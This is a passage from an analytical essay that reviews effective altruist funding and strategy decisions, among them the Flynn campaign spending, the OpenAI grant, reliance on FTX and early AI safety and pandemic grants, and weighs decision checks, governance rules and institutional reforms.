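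| Flynn's starting chance | Gain from the first $1 million | Break-even value of a win | Gain from $14 million | Break-even value of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (a typical supporter's guess) | 2 points | $50 million | 9.6 points | $150 million |
| 15% (recent base rate, adjusted for fundraising) | 1 point | $100 million | 4.8 points | $290 million |
| 8% (recent base rate) | 0.6 points | $180 million | 2.7 points | $520 million |
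| 4% (older base rate) | 0.3 points | $360 million | 1.3 points | $1 billion |

By Snyder-Beattie's argument about the pandemic plan, a win was worth $130 million, before discounting for government money doing less good than donated money. At that value, the $14 million fails in every row, even the one with the supporters' own odds. The first $1 million passes in the top two rows, though at 15% it would fail if government money did less than about three-quarters as much good per dollar as donated money. The small gifts are therefore still a close call, but they look somewhat worse than before.

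Under the same assumptions, an extra dollar is no longer worth spending once the total reaches about $3.8 million with a 30% starting chance, or about $1.9 million with a 15% chance. A donor who did this calculation might well have supported Flynn, but with a fraction of the money.

After the primary, one defender said they would have made the bet again. They calculated that $13 million for a 30% chance of the nomination, followed by an 80% chance of winning in November, came to about $50 million per seat. This calculation attributes the whole 30% chance to the money. If Flynn had an 8% chance without it, the cost was about $75 million per seat, which is still a good price. The defender's case depends on whether money could raise an unknown candidate's chance from 8% to 30%. In the rerun, the gain is less than ten points even with the supporters' odds. Donors who argue that their candidate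 is an exception are sometimes right, but they should have to say what makes the candidate different.

Porter and Treul published their paper after the race, but the Brookings article appeared well before the race and cited their earlier work on the trend. A donor could have found enough evidence in February 2022 to doubt the 30%.

### A line for other people's reactions

A required line in each estimate for the responses of rivals, opponents and governments would have corrected an official estimate in 2007, when Congress debated whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, a program that covered part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that the program would cost taxpayers money because they assumed that, without it, Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing after an attack.

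*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND analysts varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from zero to 100%. They ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs and found that the two that mattered most were this share and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the program saved taxpayers money. The officials' estimate had the wrong sign because they unrealistically assumed that Congress would pay no compensation. Congress renewed the program.

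Sam Altman's case for founding OpenAI also left out Google's response. To include it, he would have had to estimate how much faster DeepMind would work once it had a competitor. Any substantial speedup would have outweighed the small cut in accident risk that he could expect from replacing DeepMind as leader. Open Philanthropy's staff would have had to make a similar estimate for the 2017 grant, although a fair guess might only have made the grant smaller.

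The discount for opponents can be hard to get right. Neyman set it at 10% and later thought the attacks had helped Bores. But including even a poor guess gives other people something to correct.

### Asking outsiders to look

Someone with no stake in a project can redo its estimate from the original inputs. This works well for calculation mistakes, as when GiveWell found the errors in the deworming spreadsheet. It works less well for guesses, because the person checking, like Dickens, often has no better guesses. But Daniel Kokotajlo did have different views about Cotra's inputs, and a donor who had seen his median of 2030 beside hers of 2050 would have had good reason to plan for an earlier date as well.

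A stranger would probably also have noticed that Snyder-Beattie's estimate for Flynn did not cover millions of dollars of advertising.

A funder can also pay for criticism. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest, which it called the "spiritual successor" to a competition that ended when the FTX Future Fund did. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays on the probability that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2043, and on the probability that, if it arrived by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe by losing control of it.

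Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest received 135 entries, and six winners shared $225,000, according to Schukraft (2023) in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risks, and called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

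The contest seems to have changed little. An Open Philanthropy employee told readers that the winning essays, taken together, had not moved the judges' views very much. The judges had looked for the best challenges, so the winners were naturally more skeptical about the danger than the judges were. Schukraft explained that the judges sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected, but didn't say which arguments had persuaded the judges. Several readers asked for that information, and one feared that most of the effort would be wasted without it.

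The contest may have worked even though it did not change the judges' views, since those views may have been right. But its two questions were about how soon AI would come and how dangerous it would be, not whether Open Philanthropy's grants increased or reduced the danger. Even a perfect essay on either question would not have identified the harm that the case for the OpenAI grant left out. One of the two first prizes also went to an argument that financial markets did not expect advanced AI within 30 years, when Cotra's forecast already erred on the late side. A prize for the best objection to one large grant, offered before the money was committed, would have been more useful. Hoffman wrote such an objection without being offered a prize, but it came a few weeks too late to affect the decision.

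### One chain of reasoning or many rough arguments

Karnofsky's 2014 essay contrasts two ways of making a decision. In "sequence thinking", a person builds a single model, fills in a best guess at each step, and accepts the conclusion. In "cluster thinking", the person considers the decision from several angles, works out what to do according to each, and gives little weight to the uncertain ones, however large the benefits they imply.

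His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. The sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, for weak evidence and for doubts about the organization. He cuts the space estimate four times, by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, for speculation, doubts about the organization, expert opinion and the poor record of such charities. Together, the cuts leave a quarter of the vaccine estimate and one part in 8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times as high, which can easily happen when the payoff is the future of humanity.

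A cluster thinker weighs the same considerations separately. The calculation favors space, but it is very uncertain. Expert opinion, the quality of the organization and the record of similar charities all favor vaccines, and each is fairly reliable, so the cluster thinker chooses vaccines. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than an argument that it is ten times as good.

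GiveWell's essay defends this partly by pointing out that good forecasting systems combine several models and don't let one extreme result dominate. One critic found the distinction unclear, because a person can also examine each step in a chain from several angles. That is true, but doing so would not stop one enormous number from determining the result. Karnofsky also thought sequence thinking was better for discovering new ideas, and observed that people who rely on it often start with a poorer understanding of a subject but eventually reach greater depth.

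Three years later, Karnofsky's organization made the OpenAI grant. Its staff listed several benefits, but most assumed that OpenAI would become important and that a close relationship with it would be good, so those benefits should have counted as one argument. There were also reasons for caution, since the grant was far larger than anything the funder had given in the field and the funder's advisers worked for OpenAI. A cluster thinker could still have made a grant, though probably a smaller one.

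### Plans that work in many futures

Public planners have a more systematic method called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed plan and run a model of it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which the plan fails, change the plan, and test it again. They aim to find a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

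The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 that ignored climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested it in 200 cases. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than its best estimate. These failures occurred when less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imports more than expected, all at the same time. Keeping the same first steps but reviewing the plan every five years cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with reviews, more recycling and more water stored for dry years, which failed in 25.

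These failures happened in a model, and the people who counted them had developed the method. So the example shows that analysts found a weakness and designed a plan to avoid it, but not that customers ended up better off.

Effective altruists heard about such methods before making most of their decisions of the 2020s. In *How to think about an uncertain future*, weeatquince (2020) argued that people trying to improve the distant future relied too much on expected-value calculations, which suit health charities with good evidence better than they suit AI. weeatquince cited planners who write down a plan's "load-bearing assumptions", and banks that responded to the 2008 crisis by ranking risks by their size and the bank's vulnerability, with little attention to likelihood. A charity funded by FTX could have asked what would happen if that funding stopped, without estimating the odds, and the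 answer would have given it a reason to hold reserves or delay hiring.

Robust decision making still requires someone to choose which futures count. Founding Anthropic does badly if a faster race adds a lot of danger, and staying out does badly if careless companies would otherwise win. Because neither choice is acceptable in every future, the founders would have had to decide which futures were more likely, which requires the probabilities the method was meant to avoid.

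### What each check would have changed

The table assumes that people would have acted on what they found. If a row omits one of the earlier cases, that check would probably have changed nothing in that case.

| Check | Would have changed the decision | Would have changed only the size of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking toward a prior | $19 million for Bores | OpenAI grant |
| Ranges instead of single figures | None | Reliance on FTX; plans that assumed late AI |
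| Sensitivity analysis | Neglecting lawmakers | Plans that assumed late AI |
| Base rates | None | $14 million for Flynn |
| Market or forecaster odds | None | None |
| A line for reactions | Founding OpenAI | OpenAI grant |
| Replication by an outsider | None | $14 million for Flynn; plans that assumed late AI |
| Paid criticism | None | OpenAI grant |
| Weighing many arguments | None | OpenAI grant; reliance on FTX |
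| Robust decision making | Reliance on FTX | Plans that assumed late AI |

No single check would have reversed more than one decision. The table omits the direct gifts to Bores because they pass every check, and the small gifts to Flynn because they stay close to break-even.

Founding Anthropic is missing for a different reason. Better numbers help when someone can name the effect that was left out and find evidence about its size. A careful person could have roughly estimated the diminishing returns of advertising, how often newcomers lose primaries, and the chance that a donor goes bankrupt. But whether Anthropic reduces the danger depends on how fast its rivals would have moved without it, which nobody can observe. If its founders had included a line for rivals' reactions in 2021, they would have had to face this question. They could still reasonably have guessed either half a percentage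 point of added risk, which makes the company look beneficial, or two points, which makes it look harmful.

The OpenAI grant has the same problem, since nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without the money and the endorsement. A funder could put a range on each effect, shrink both estimates and pay critics to challenge them, and still not know whether the grant did good.

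## Which rules and institutions would have caught the errors?

More accurate estimates could not have settled whether the OpenAI grant did good, and they would not have stopped Sam Bankman-Fried from spending his customers' deposits. Some safeguards apply whatever the estimate is. For example, a rule might require trustees to leave the room when a friend's grant is discussed, even if the grant looks superb. Such rules will sometimes block good actions, so people who judge actions by their results need a reason to accept them.

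### Why someone who cares about results might follow rules

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argued that people evolved to believe they are acting for the good of the group while doing things that benefit themselves. A revolutionary may sincerely think he is better than the corrupt rulers he overthrows, then become corrupt himself without having planned to. If Yudkowsky is right, a person's conclusion that breaking a rule would do more good than harm is weak evidence that it would.

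Someone's conclusion that breaking a promise would be best can be weak evidence that it is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose breaking a promise would be best in one of 100 tempting cases, and the person always recognizes that case. Suppose self-interest also leads them wrongly to the same conclusion in 10% of the other 99. They would then break about eleven promises, and only one breach would be justified. Someone who never breaks a promise does better, unless a justified breach does about ten times as much good as an unjustified one does harm.

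People who work on existential risk can easily believe they have found such a case, because they see such large stakes. But the size of the stakes is part of the estimate, and self-interest can distort that too. A rule that allowed exceptions whenever the stakes were high enough would rarely constrain anyone who works on preventing human extinction.

The evolutionary story is speculative, but the case for rules doesn't depend on it. Even unselfish people are bad at predicting consequences, and outsiders can check whether someone kept a promise much more easily than whether a calculation was honest. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that only an "archangel", with complete knowledge and no bias toward itself, could safely work out the best act every time, and that everyone else should mostly follow settled rules.

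Richard Ngo thinks the history of the AI companies supports this view. In *What just happened?* he argues that the future could go in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find a scenario in which the convenient project helps. He admits that he joined OpenAI in large part for the money, prestige and closeness to power that come with important work.

Some of Ngo's readers replied that people choose convenient rules too. An employee can decide that honesty only means never lying, while a critic thinks it also means correcting a false impression of their employer. Two people who value integrity may disagree about whether it allows them to make AI more capable.

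This is a good reply to a personal rule written on the day of the decision, but it is weaker against rules that other people set beforehand, such as the one that barred Bankman-Fried from spending customers' deposits. Published rules are also harder to abandon quietly. A changed forecast can pass for a response to new evidence, but because Anthropic had put its commitment in writing, critics could see that the company had withdrawn it.

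### What if every like-minded group did the same?

Ngo recommends that people decide as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves. The inevitability argument often fails this test. Suppose three safety-minded groups are each considering building a stronger model. Each group that builds one gains research worth 1 unit. The first to build sets off a race and does 4 units of harm, the second adds 1.5, and the third adds 0.5. A group that assumes the other two will build anyway expects to add only 0.5 units of harm, for a net gain of 0.5. If all three reason this way, together they gain 3 units of research and do 6 units of harm.

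The result depends on whether the other builders are following the same reasoning. If the other two are companies that care nothing for safety and would build regardless, the careful group adds only half a unit of harm, and on these numbers it should build. So before relying on "someone else will do it", a group needs to ask whether the others would be acting on the same argument.

In 2015, DeepMind's founders feared AI, as Sam Altman did. Altman could have asked what would happen if everyone who distrusted the leading laboratory founded another one. Even without estimating how DeepMind would react, he could have seen that there would be more laboratories and less time for caution.

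The same test also catches excessive caution. If every AI safety group avoids lawmakers, nobody finds out whether lawmakers would listen. The test would also have helped campaign donors, because a price per vote that is right for the next few thousand dollars can't be right for all donors' money combined.

One of Ngo's reasons for the test is that people copy what respected members of a field do. Another is that underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it, because the actions of people who underestimate it matter more than they think. He would rather apply the test too often than too rarely, even if that means losing some good projects.

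A researcher whose group had kept quiet about ways to make models more capable objected that people get "~zero credit for steps not taken". Daniel Kokotajlo is widely trusted because he joined OpenAI, left on principle and then warned the public. Had he been more farsighted and never joined, he would have had trouble getting noticed. If groups that hold back lose staff and funding, people who ignore the test will end up running the field. Donors could pay for restraint, but they can rarely verify what a group chose not to do. Ngo answers that a few leaders who do this well make it easier for others, which is probably true, but those leaders still bear most of the burden.

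### Choosing who decides

Recusal keeps people with a personal stake out of a decision, so nobody has to prove that friendship or money has affected their judgment. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. The funder's legal team then recommends what to do, from telling the people who approve the grant about the conflict to taking the investigator off the grant. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests they attend as observers instead.

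If Open Philanthropy had applied such a recusal policy strictly in 2017, Holden Karnofsky would probably not have joined OpenAI's board, and advice from OpenAI's own researchers would have counted for less. The policy would not have stopped the grant itself. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but disclosure alone did not change who was involved.

Recusal also has a drawback in a small field, where the people who know most tend to have the most ties. Zach Robinson became chief executive of Effective Ventures' American charity in January 2023. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, he worries slightly that its board members now recuse themselves so often that the board loses useful votes.

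Requiring several informed parties to agree is a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. It makes most sense for irreversible steps. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposed such a norm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to it, and notes that the 2016 paper concedes that history does not clearly support the norm.

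Someone must also choose whose consent is required. If Altman had needed the consent of other informed people to start OpenAI in 2015, DeepMind's founders would have been an obvious choice, and they had a commercial reason to refuse. A weaker rule that required only consultation would have changed little in 2017, because Open Philanthropy did ask other laboratories and safety groups for their views before it made its grant to OpenAI.

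Having several donors protects a charity when one of them fails. If each donor has a 20% chance of being unable to pay, a charity with four donors who fail independently has about a one in 600 chance of losing all its funding, compared with 20% for a charity with one donor. If all four hold shares in the same AI companies, the chance may return to nearly 20%. More donors also make the unilateralist's curse worse, because a harmful project can get funded if just one of them misjudges it.

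A group can also make bad decisions because people who know of a problem keep quiet. Effective Ventures now lets staff report concerns to several people, some more involved in effective altruism than others, or write to its boards anonymously. These procedures suit misconduct inside an organization, but they would not have helped people who doubted Carrick Flynn's chances and feared community leaders' disapproval, because no employer's policy covers that. Campaign organizers can invite objections in private, as Eric Neyman did for Alex Bores, and publish them without names.

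Better channels for sharing concerns might also have made charities more careful about FTX. In a 2023 discussion of reforms, one commenter recalled that people had been concerned about Bankman-Fried since the early days of Alameda but had mostly whispered about it. Those concerns could have given a charity a reason to depend on him less, even though they would not have proved fraud.

### Making decisions easier to reverse

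People judge their own projects more generously once they have put years into them, so it helps to decide in advance what would make them stop. A useful exit condition specifies an event that outsiders can observe and a deadline for responding publicly. Open Philanthropy planned a review after three years but did not promise to publish it. It could have promised in 2017 that if OpenAI took money from investors, it would explain within six months whether it still thought the partnership reduced risk. OpenAI would have triggered that promise in 2019, when it set up its for-profit company. Flynn's backers could also have made any spending beyond the first $1 million depend on an independent poll.

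Ngo suggests a looser version, in which people state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on and say so when those beliefs change. He wants individuals to do this because no one person has to answer for a group's statement. His example is Anthropic's unannounced early plan to stay behind the leading companies. According to Ngo, no employee has publicly resigned over the change of plan.

Another rule is to prefer plans that do little harm if their premises are wrong. In 2022 some Effective Ventures projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were drawing on funds the group had not assigned to them. Robinson calls this "a clear mistake". A rule against spending money before it arrives would have prevented it without anyone having to guess whether FTX was sound.

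Following the rule lowers the expected benefit when default is unlikely. Suppose a charity that hires at once achieves 10 units if a promised gift arrives and loses 5 if it doesn't, while one that waits for the money achieves 8 or loses 1. If the chance of default is 10%, hiring at once is worth 8.5 units on average and waiting is worth 7.1. Waiting is better only if the chance of default is above one in three. A charity that waits therefore gives up 1.4 units on average to protect itself in case its 10% estimate is badly wrong, which is worthwhile when the whole promise depends on one man's cryptocurrency.

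Founding OpenAI fails this rule, because a new competitor makes the danger worse if competition leaves less time for caution. The 2017 grant would have done better under the rule if it had funded safety research, as OpenAI first asked about, instead of general support. Even then it might have done harm, since safety researchers' work on human feedback later helped produce ChatGPT.

Airlines and hospitals use blameless reviews to find out which procedures allowed a failure. The reviewers don't try to punish anyone, so that people will describe what they did. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures instead paid the law firm Mintz to investigate what people at the charity had known. The investigation and related legal work cost more than $750,000, and the charity has not published the details.

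Robinson argues against a further public inquiry because the people with new information have legal and personal reasons not to cooperate, and an investigator who promised them anonymity could not show the public enough to restore trust. This is a strong objection to an inquiry into who knew what, but a much weaker one to a blameless review, which can leave out names and still serve its purpose. Robinson's own account of projects spending money they had been promised names nobody, and any charity can learn from it.

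A more serious difficulty is that blameless reviews work best inside a company, where managers can act on the findings. Outsiders have no such authority over a major funder, and if they are not allowed to blame its staff either, they lose one of the few kinds of pressure they have.

### How the rules score

The table covers decisions that were wrong or doubtful given what people knew at the time, and assumes people would have obeyed each rule.

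| Rule | Would probably have prevented | Would have reduced the size or the damage | Who could have enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and obeying the law | FTX's use of customers' deposits | None | Courts and regulators |
| Recusal | Karnofsky's board seat | OpenAI grant | Open Philanthropy's leaders |
| Exit conditions and dated public reviews | None | OpenAI grant; $14 million for Flynn; Anthropic's move to the front | The organization itself, or a funder through a contract |
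| Agreement before an irreversible step | None | Founding OpenAI | Nobody |
| Several independent donors | None | Reliance on FTX | Charities' boards |
| Protection for dissent | None | $14 million for Flynn; reliance on FTX | Employers and forum moderators |
| Blameless reviews | None | $19 million for Bores, if Flynn's backers had published one | Funders and boards |
| Plans that do little harm if wrong | Founding OpenAI; reliance on FTX | OpenAI grant | Founders and charities' boards |
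| Asking what happens if every like-minded group does it | Founding OpenAI; neglecting lawmakers | $19 million for Bores | Nobody |

The last two rules would have prevented the most, but they are the vaguest. A founder can usually argue that a plan is safe enough or that no other group is truly like-minded. Recusal prevents less, but it is much easier to tell whether someone has obeyed it.

### Who can make anyone obey?

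Bankman-Fried took his customers' money even though the law already forbade it. A rule is effective only if someone will notice when it is broken and can do something about it.

Organizations can easily escape rules they set for themselves. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, outsiders could complain but could not enforce it. Many people in AI safety rely on trust in such cases. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo's warning that they trust Anthropic too much, as they once trusted OpenAI.

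OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that a board's legal authority to dismiss an executive is not enough when the staff and the largest investor want the executive back. Charity boards have a different weakness, because they often answer mainly to themselves. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) (2025) reports in its accounts that existing trustees elect new ones. Trustees who share a mistaken belief about a donor may well choose successors who share it.

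Courts are harder to ignore, but they act late, as they did with Bankman-Fried, and they enforce only laws and contracts. A funder can make some of its own conditions legally binding by paying in installments and stating in the agreement what would stop the next payment. This would have worked better for a grant paid over three years than for a campaign that spends everything in three months.

Regulators can demand information that a donor or journalist can't get. The Charity Commission, which oversees charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures' British charity in December 2022. According to its *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Commission used its legal powers several times to obtain documents and information from the trustees and others. One trustee had been chief executive of FTX's foundation and another had advised its Future Fund, so it was not always clear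 whom they were acting for. The charity had also failed to follow or regularly review its financial policies as its income grew.

The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX's money or of trustees acting against the charity's interests. It could have discovered the weak procedures before FTX failed, but it opened the inquiry only after the charity reported itself eight days after the bankruptcy. The Commission's job is to check that trustees look after a charity properly, and passing that check is little evidence that the charity's strategy makes AI safer.

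Robinson thinks uncovering the fraud would have required, at a minimum, expert audits of FTX's finances. A charity can't order an audit of its donor, but it can refuse to hire staff based on a promised donation from someone who won't show audited accounts. Outside evaluators of AI companies also depend on permission, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show. California's SB 53 makes outsiders less dependent on permission by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety plan, though developers can still write a weak one.

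### What effective altruists changed after 2022

Effective Ventures has replaced every member of both its boards since FTX collapsed. It asks new members to fill in forms about investments, gifts and close relationships, and asks all members to declare conflicts at each vote. Not all of this was a response to the collapse. The Charity Commission found that in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, the British charity had begun requiring trustees to disclose conflicts when they joined.

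The group also requires its projects to keep reserves, and checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson doubts that this check would have caught FTX, because the screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct.

Some evidence suggests that people follow the new rules. Robinson reports that board members often step aside even when the policy doesn't require it, and that at least one project decided not to seek money from a particular donor. However, the group had not returned any gift because of its checks, and it had let regular reminders about its policies lapse while its projects were leaving. Most of this evidence comes from Robinson, who was in charge of many of the reforms. There is some outside confirmation from the Charity Commission, which found that the British charity had strengthened its policies and its finance and legal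 teams.

Effective Ventures then decided to break itself up so that a lawsuit or scandal at one project would no longer endanger the rest. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours have both become independent. But the separation is incomplete. The new boards 80,000 Hours announced included an Open Philanthropy employee and the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism. These people know the field well but are poorly placed to challenge a belief that the whole movement shares.

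The Centre itself had still not left by early 2026, according to *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a progress report by the Centre's chief of staff and Robinson, now its chief executive. In July 2025 the Centre also absorbed EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that had been a separate project.

Reform of the movement as a whole got much less attention. In 2023 Julia Wise, who worked at the Centre, led a project with two colleagues from other organizations to find useful changes. Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries, and the project took roughly two person-months. The team found few changes that were clearly beneficial, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a given change would help or do harm. They wanted a full investigation of the movement's ties to FTX, but knew of nobody conducting one. One participant in the discussion suggested that no organization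 was well placed to do it, since Open Philanthropy had been something of a competitor to FTX's foundation and the Centre had taken the foundation's money.

Wise's team thought a wider range of donors would be more clearly beneficial than most other reforms but harder to achieve. Progress has been slow. The Centre hired a director for EA Funds in January 2026, and its animal welfare fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety, was still in "maintenance mode" while it waited for a full-time head.

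## Would the same safeguards have blocked the bets that succeeded?

A funder that refused every speculative bet would avoid the bad ones but also miss the good ones, and readers can't tell from a collection of failures how much good it would miss. Two older bets by much the same people now look good. A few donors and researchers took up AI safety before 2015, when most experts dismissed the danger, and Open Philanthropy paid for pandemic preparedness before COVID. In both cases people made the expected-value argument mainly in words.

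### The case for betting against the experts

Holden Karnofsky defended hits-based giving in an April 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He argued that a rule that would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable is probably wrong for this kind of giving, even if it is sensible elsewhere. He therefore rejected several familiar rules. A funder that requires strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and funded. A funder that defers to experts will also miss neglected ideas, though he wanted his staff to know what experts thought and considered it a bad sign if no experts agreed with them.

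He also opposed strict rules on conflicts of interest. Barring his friends from advising him or seeking grants would have excluded "some of the people whose opinions I value most". He preferred to disclose his ties, look hard for counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no such ties.

The essay did rule out deception and coercion, and it told staff to consider how much damage a misguided project could do. If they had followed that advice for the OpenAI grant the next year, they could have noticed the harm missing from their case. The grant is therefore weaker evidence against hits-based giving than it first appears.

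Karnofsky's historical examples are weaker than his reasoning. He noted that he chose them for the size of their effects, not for whether the effects were good. He also conceded that a list of famous successes may leave out many failures, but replied that few philanthropists had been prominent enough to make the list. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to answer the title's question and offered $1,500 to anyone who carried it out.

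Coefficient Giving now also cites its own successes, such as David Baker's protein-design laboratory, which it began funding in 2017. Baker won a Nobel Prize in 2024, but he was already a leader in the field in 2017.

### AI safety before 2015

In 2014 almost all work on AI safety took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group in Oxford. Together they spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Their supporters argued that machines could become far more capable than people, that such machines would not automatically share human values, and that hardly anyone was preparing for them. Some added that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation, but Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected that argument.

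Karnofsky heard the case in 2007 and could follow its basic logic, but he recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he felt unqualified to judge it. No impressive experts had endorsed MIRI, so he inferred that experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

Karnofsky (2012) explained publicly why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI. Besides the missing endorsements, he complained that MIRI had no good way to test its progress. He expected advanced AI to work as a "tool" that shows its user the options, as Google Maps does, rather than as an "agent" that acts by itself. He also put the chance of disaster above 90% if MIRI ever built and switched on the AI it was planning.

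After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. He came to think that most of their colleagues had never considered MIRI's arguments, let alone refuted them. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), but the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. By May 2016 he was planning to make AI "a major priority", as he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016).

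Deferring to experts kept a careful funder away from AI risk for about seven years, even though those experts had not reached a judgment on it. A journalist who criticized effective altruists' interest in AI in 2015 had reasoned the same way, assuming that mainstream institutions would be responding if the danger were real. In 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong, though by then he worked for Coefficient Giving.

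Karnofsky's 2012 refusal looks better as a judgment of MIRI than of the subject. He was wrong about tool AI, since AI companies now sell agents. But he had a good objection to MIRI's plan to build an AI, and he didn't need an expert to see it. He also suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a fund until better organizations appeared, so rejecting MIRI didn't have to mean abandoning the cause.

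Funding soon came from elsewhere. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The institute awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in 2015 (Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*). By 2016, more than 50 organizations had AI safety programs, and the field spent perhaps $6.6 million.

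### Pandemic grants before COVID

In January 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff proposed giving the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank in Baltimore, $16 million spread over three years. This was the funder's largest biosecurity grant until then. Its account of the grant, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), gives two reasons: few people were studying pandemics bad enough to threaten civilization, and the field had little independent policy research. The staff thought the center had strongly influenced policy around 2001 but saw less clear evidence of influence since. They partly blamed the center's reliance on government contracts, and hoped the grant would let it make "more candid policy recommendations".

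The grant was worth about $5.3 million a year, but the staff expected the center's annual budget to grow by only $2.7 million, from $5.3 million to $8 million. Much of the rest of the grant would replace contracts the center considered less important and funding it had lost by moving to Johns Hopkins. This gave the center some independence from the government, but left it relying on one donor for about two-thirds of its budget. In 2019 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $20.2 million over three years. The grant investigator was Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who later wrote the estimate for Carrick Flynn's campaign.

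COVID soon proved the staff right to worry about pandemics, but the center's own performance was mixed. Critics reviewing its advice found that in February 2020 one of its scholars had said the virus could not be contained and had advised healthy people against wearing masks. In early March its experts were still recommending against homemade masks. Most officials said the same, so the independence Open Philanthropy had paid for made little difference on that question. Defenders pointed out that the center's director had called for more protective equipment in January, and argued that the center should be compared with other institutions, many of which did no better.

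### Do these count as successes?

In *David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad acknowledged that effective altruists were among the few groups warning of pandemics before COVID. But he said that a grant can be beneficial without being the best one available. If extinction is very unlikely, preventing malaria may do more good than preparing for a pandemic.

The two Johns Hopkins grants, which totaled $36.2 million, allow a rough check. At Coefficient Giving's standard of one healthy year for every $50, they had to save about 724,000 healthy years. If each COVID death prevented saves ten healthy years, that is about 72,000 deaths, or about 1% of the roughly seven million that governments reported. The center might have prevented that many by speeding up some part of the response, but there is no good evidence that it did. Thorstad is probably right if COVID is the only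 pandemic that counts. But the staff also wanted to prevent much worse pandemics, and nobody can observe whether the grants made those less likely.

The wider movement deserves less credit for foresight than Open Philanthropy does. One effective altruist who checked the records in December 2020 found that the Long-Term Future Fund had made five pandemic grants totaling $114,000, about 5% of what it had given to AI.

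Thorstad thinks the focus on extinction from AI was a mistake that provoked a backlash against all AI regulation. Leah Pierson, one of the interviewers, replied that jobs and funding for work on other AI risks seemed plentiful. The AI laws that California and New York passed in 2025 are also evidence against Thorstad's view.

Other skeptics accept that the early advocates were right about how powerful AI would become, but doubt that their work made it safer. They argue that companies would have studied reliability anyway, because customers want it. Defenders point to independent testing groups and government institutes, which effective altruists helped to staff, often for less than they could have earned elsewhere. But the existence of these organizations isn't evidence that the danger has fallen.

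The early work cost so little that a tiny benefit would have justified it. If MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had together spent $1.75 million every year from 2000 to 2014, the total would have been about $26 million. At $100 million per basis point, that spending had to reduce existential risk by only a quarter of a basis point. But if each lost year of preparation adds one percentage point of risk, as in the earlier example about founding AI companies, bringing advanced AI forward by a single day would cancel a benefit of that size. Early advocates contributed to the founding of both DeepMind and OpenAI, so it is easy to believe that they brought it forward by a day. The benefit and the harm may both have been much larger than a quarter of a basis point.

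Given what people knew then, paying a few researchers to study the problem was still a sound bet. The argument for doing so was plausible, nobody had refuted it, and the research itself could do little damage. The researcher Ben Garfinkel supported the field's growth but thought its classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given how much money and how many careers they had influenced (Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). If he is right, donors who treated those arguments as settled were partly lucky.

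### How well the staff predicted

Open Philanthropy's forecasts offer evidence that doesn't depend on picking out famous cases. When staff recommend a grant, they can attach predictions such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. Prieto measured their accuracy with the Brier score:

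Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

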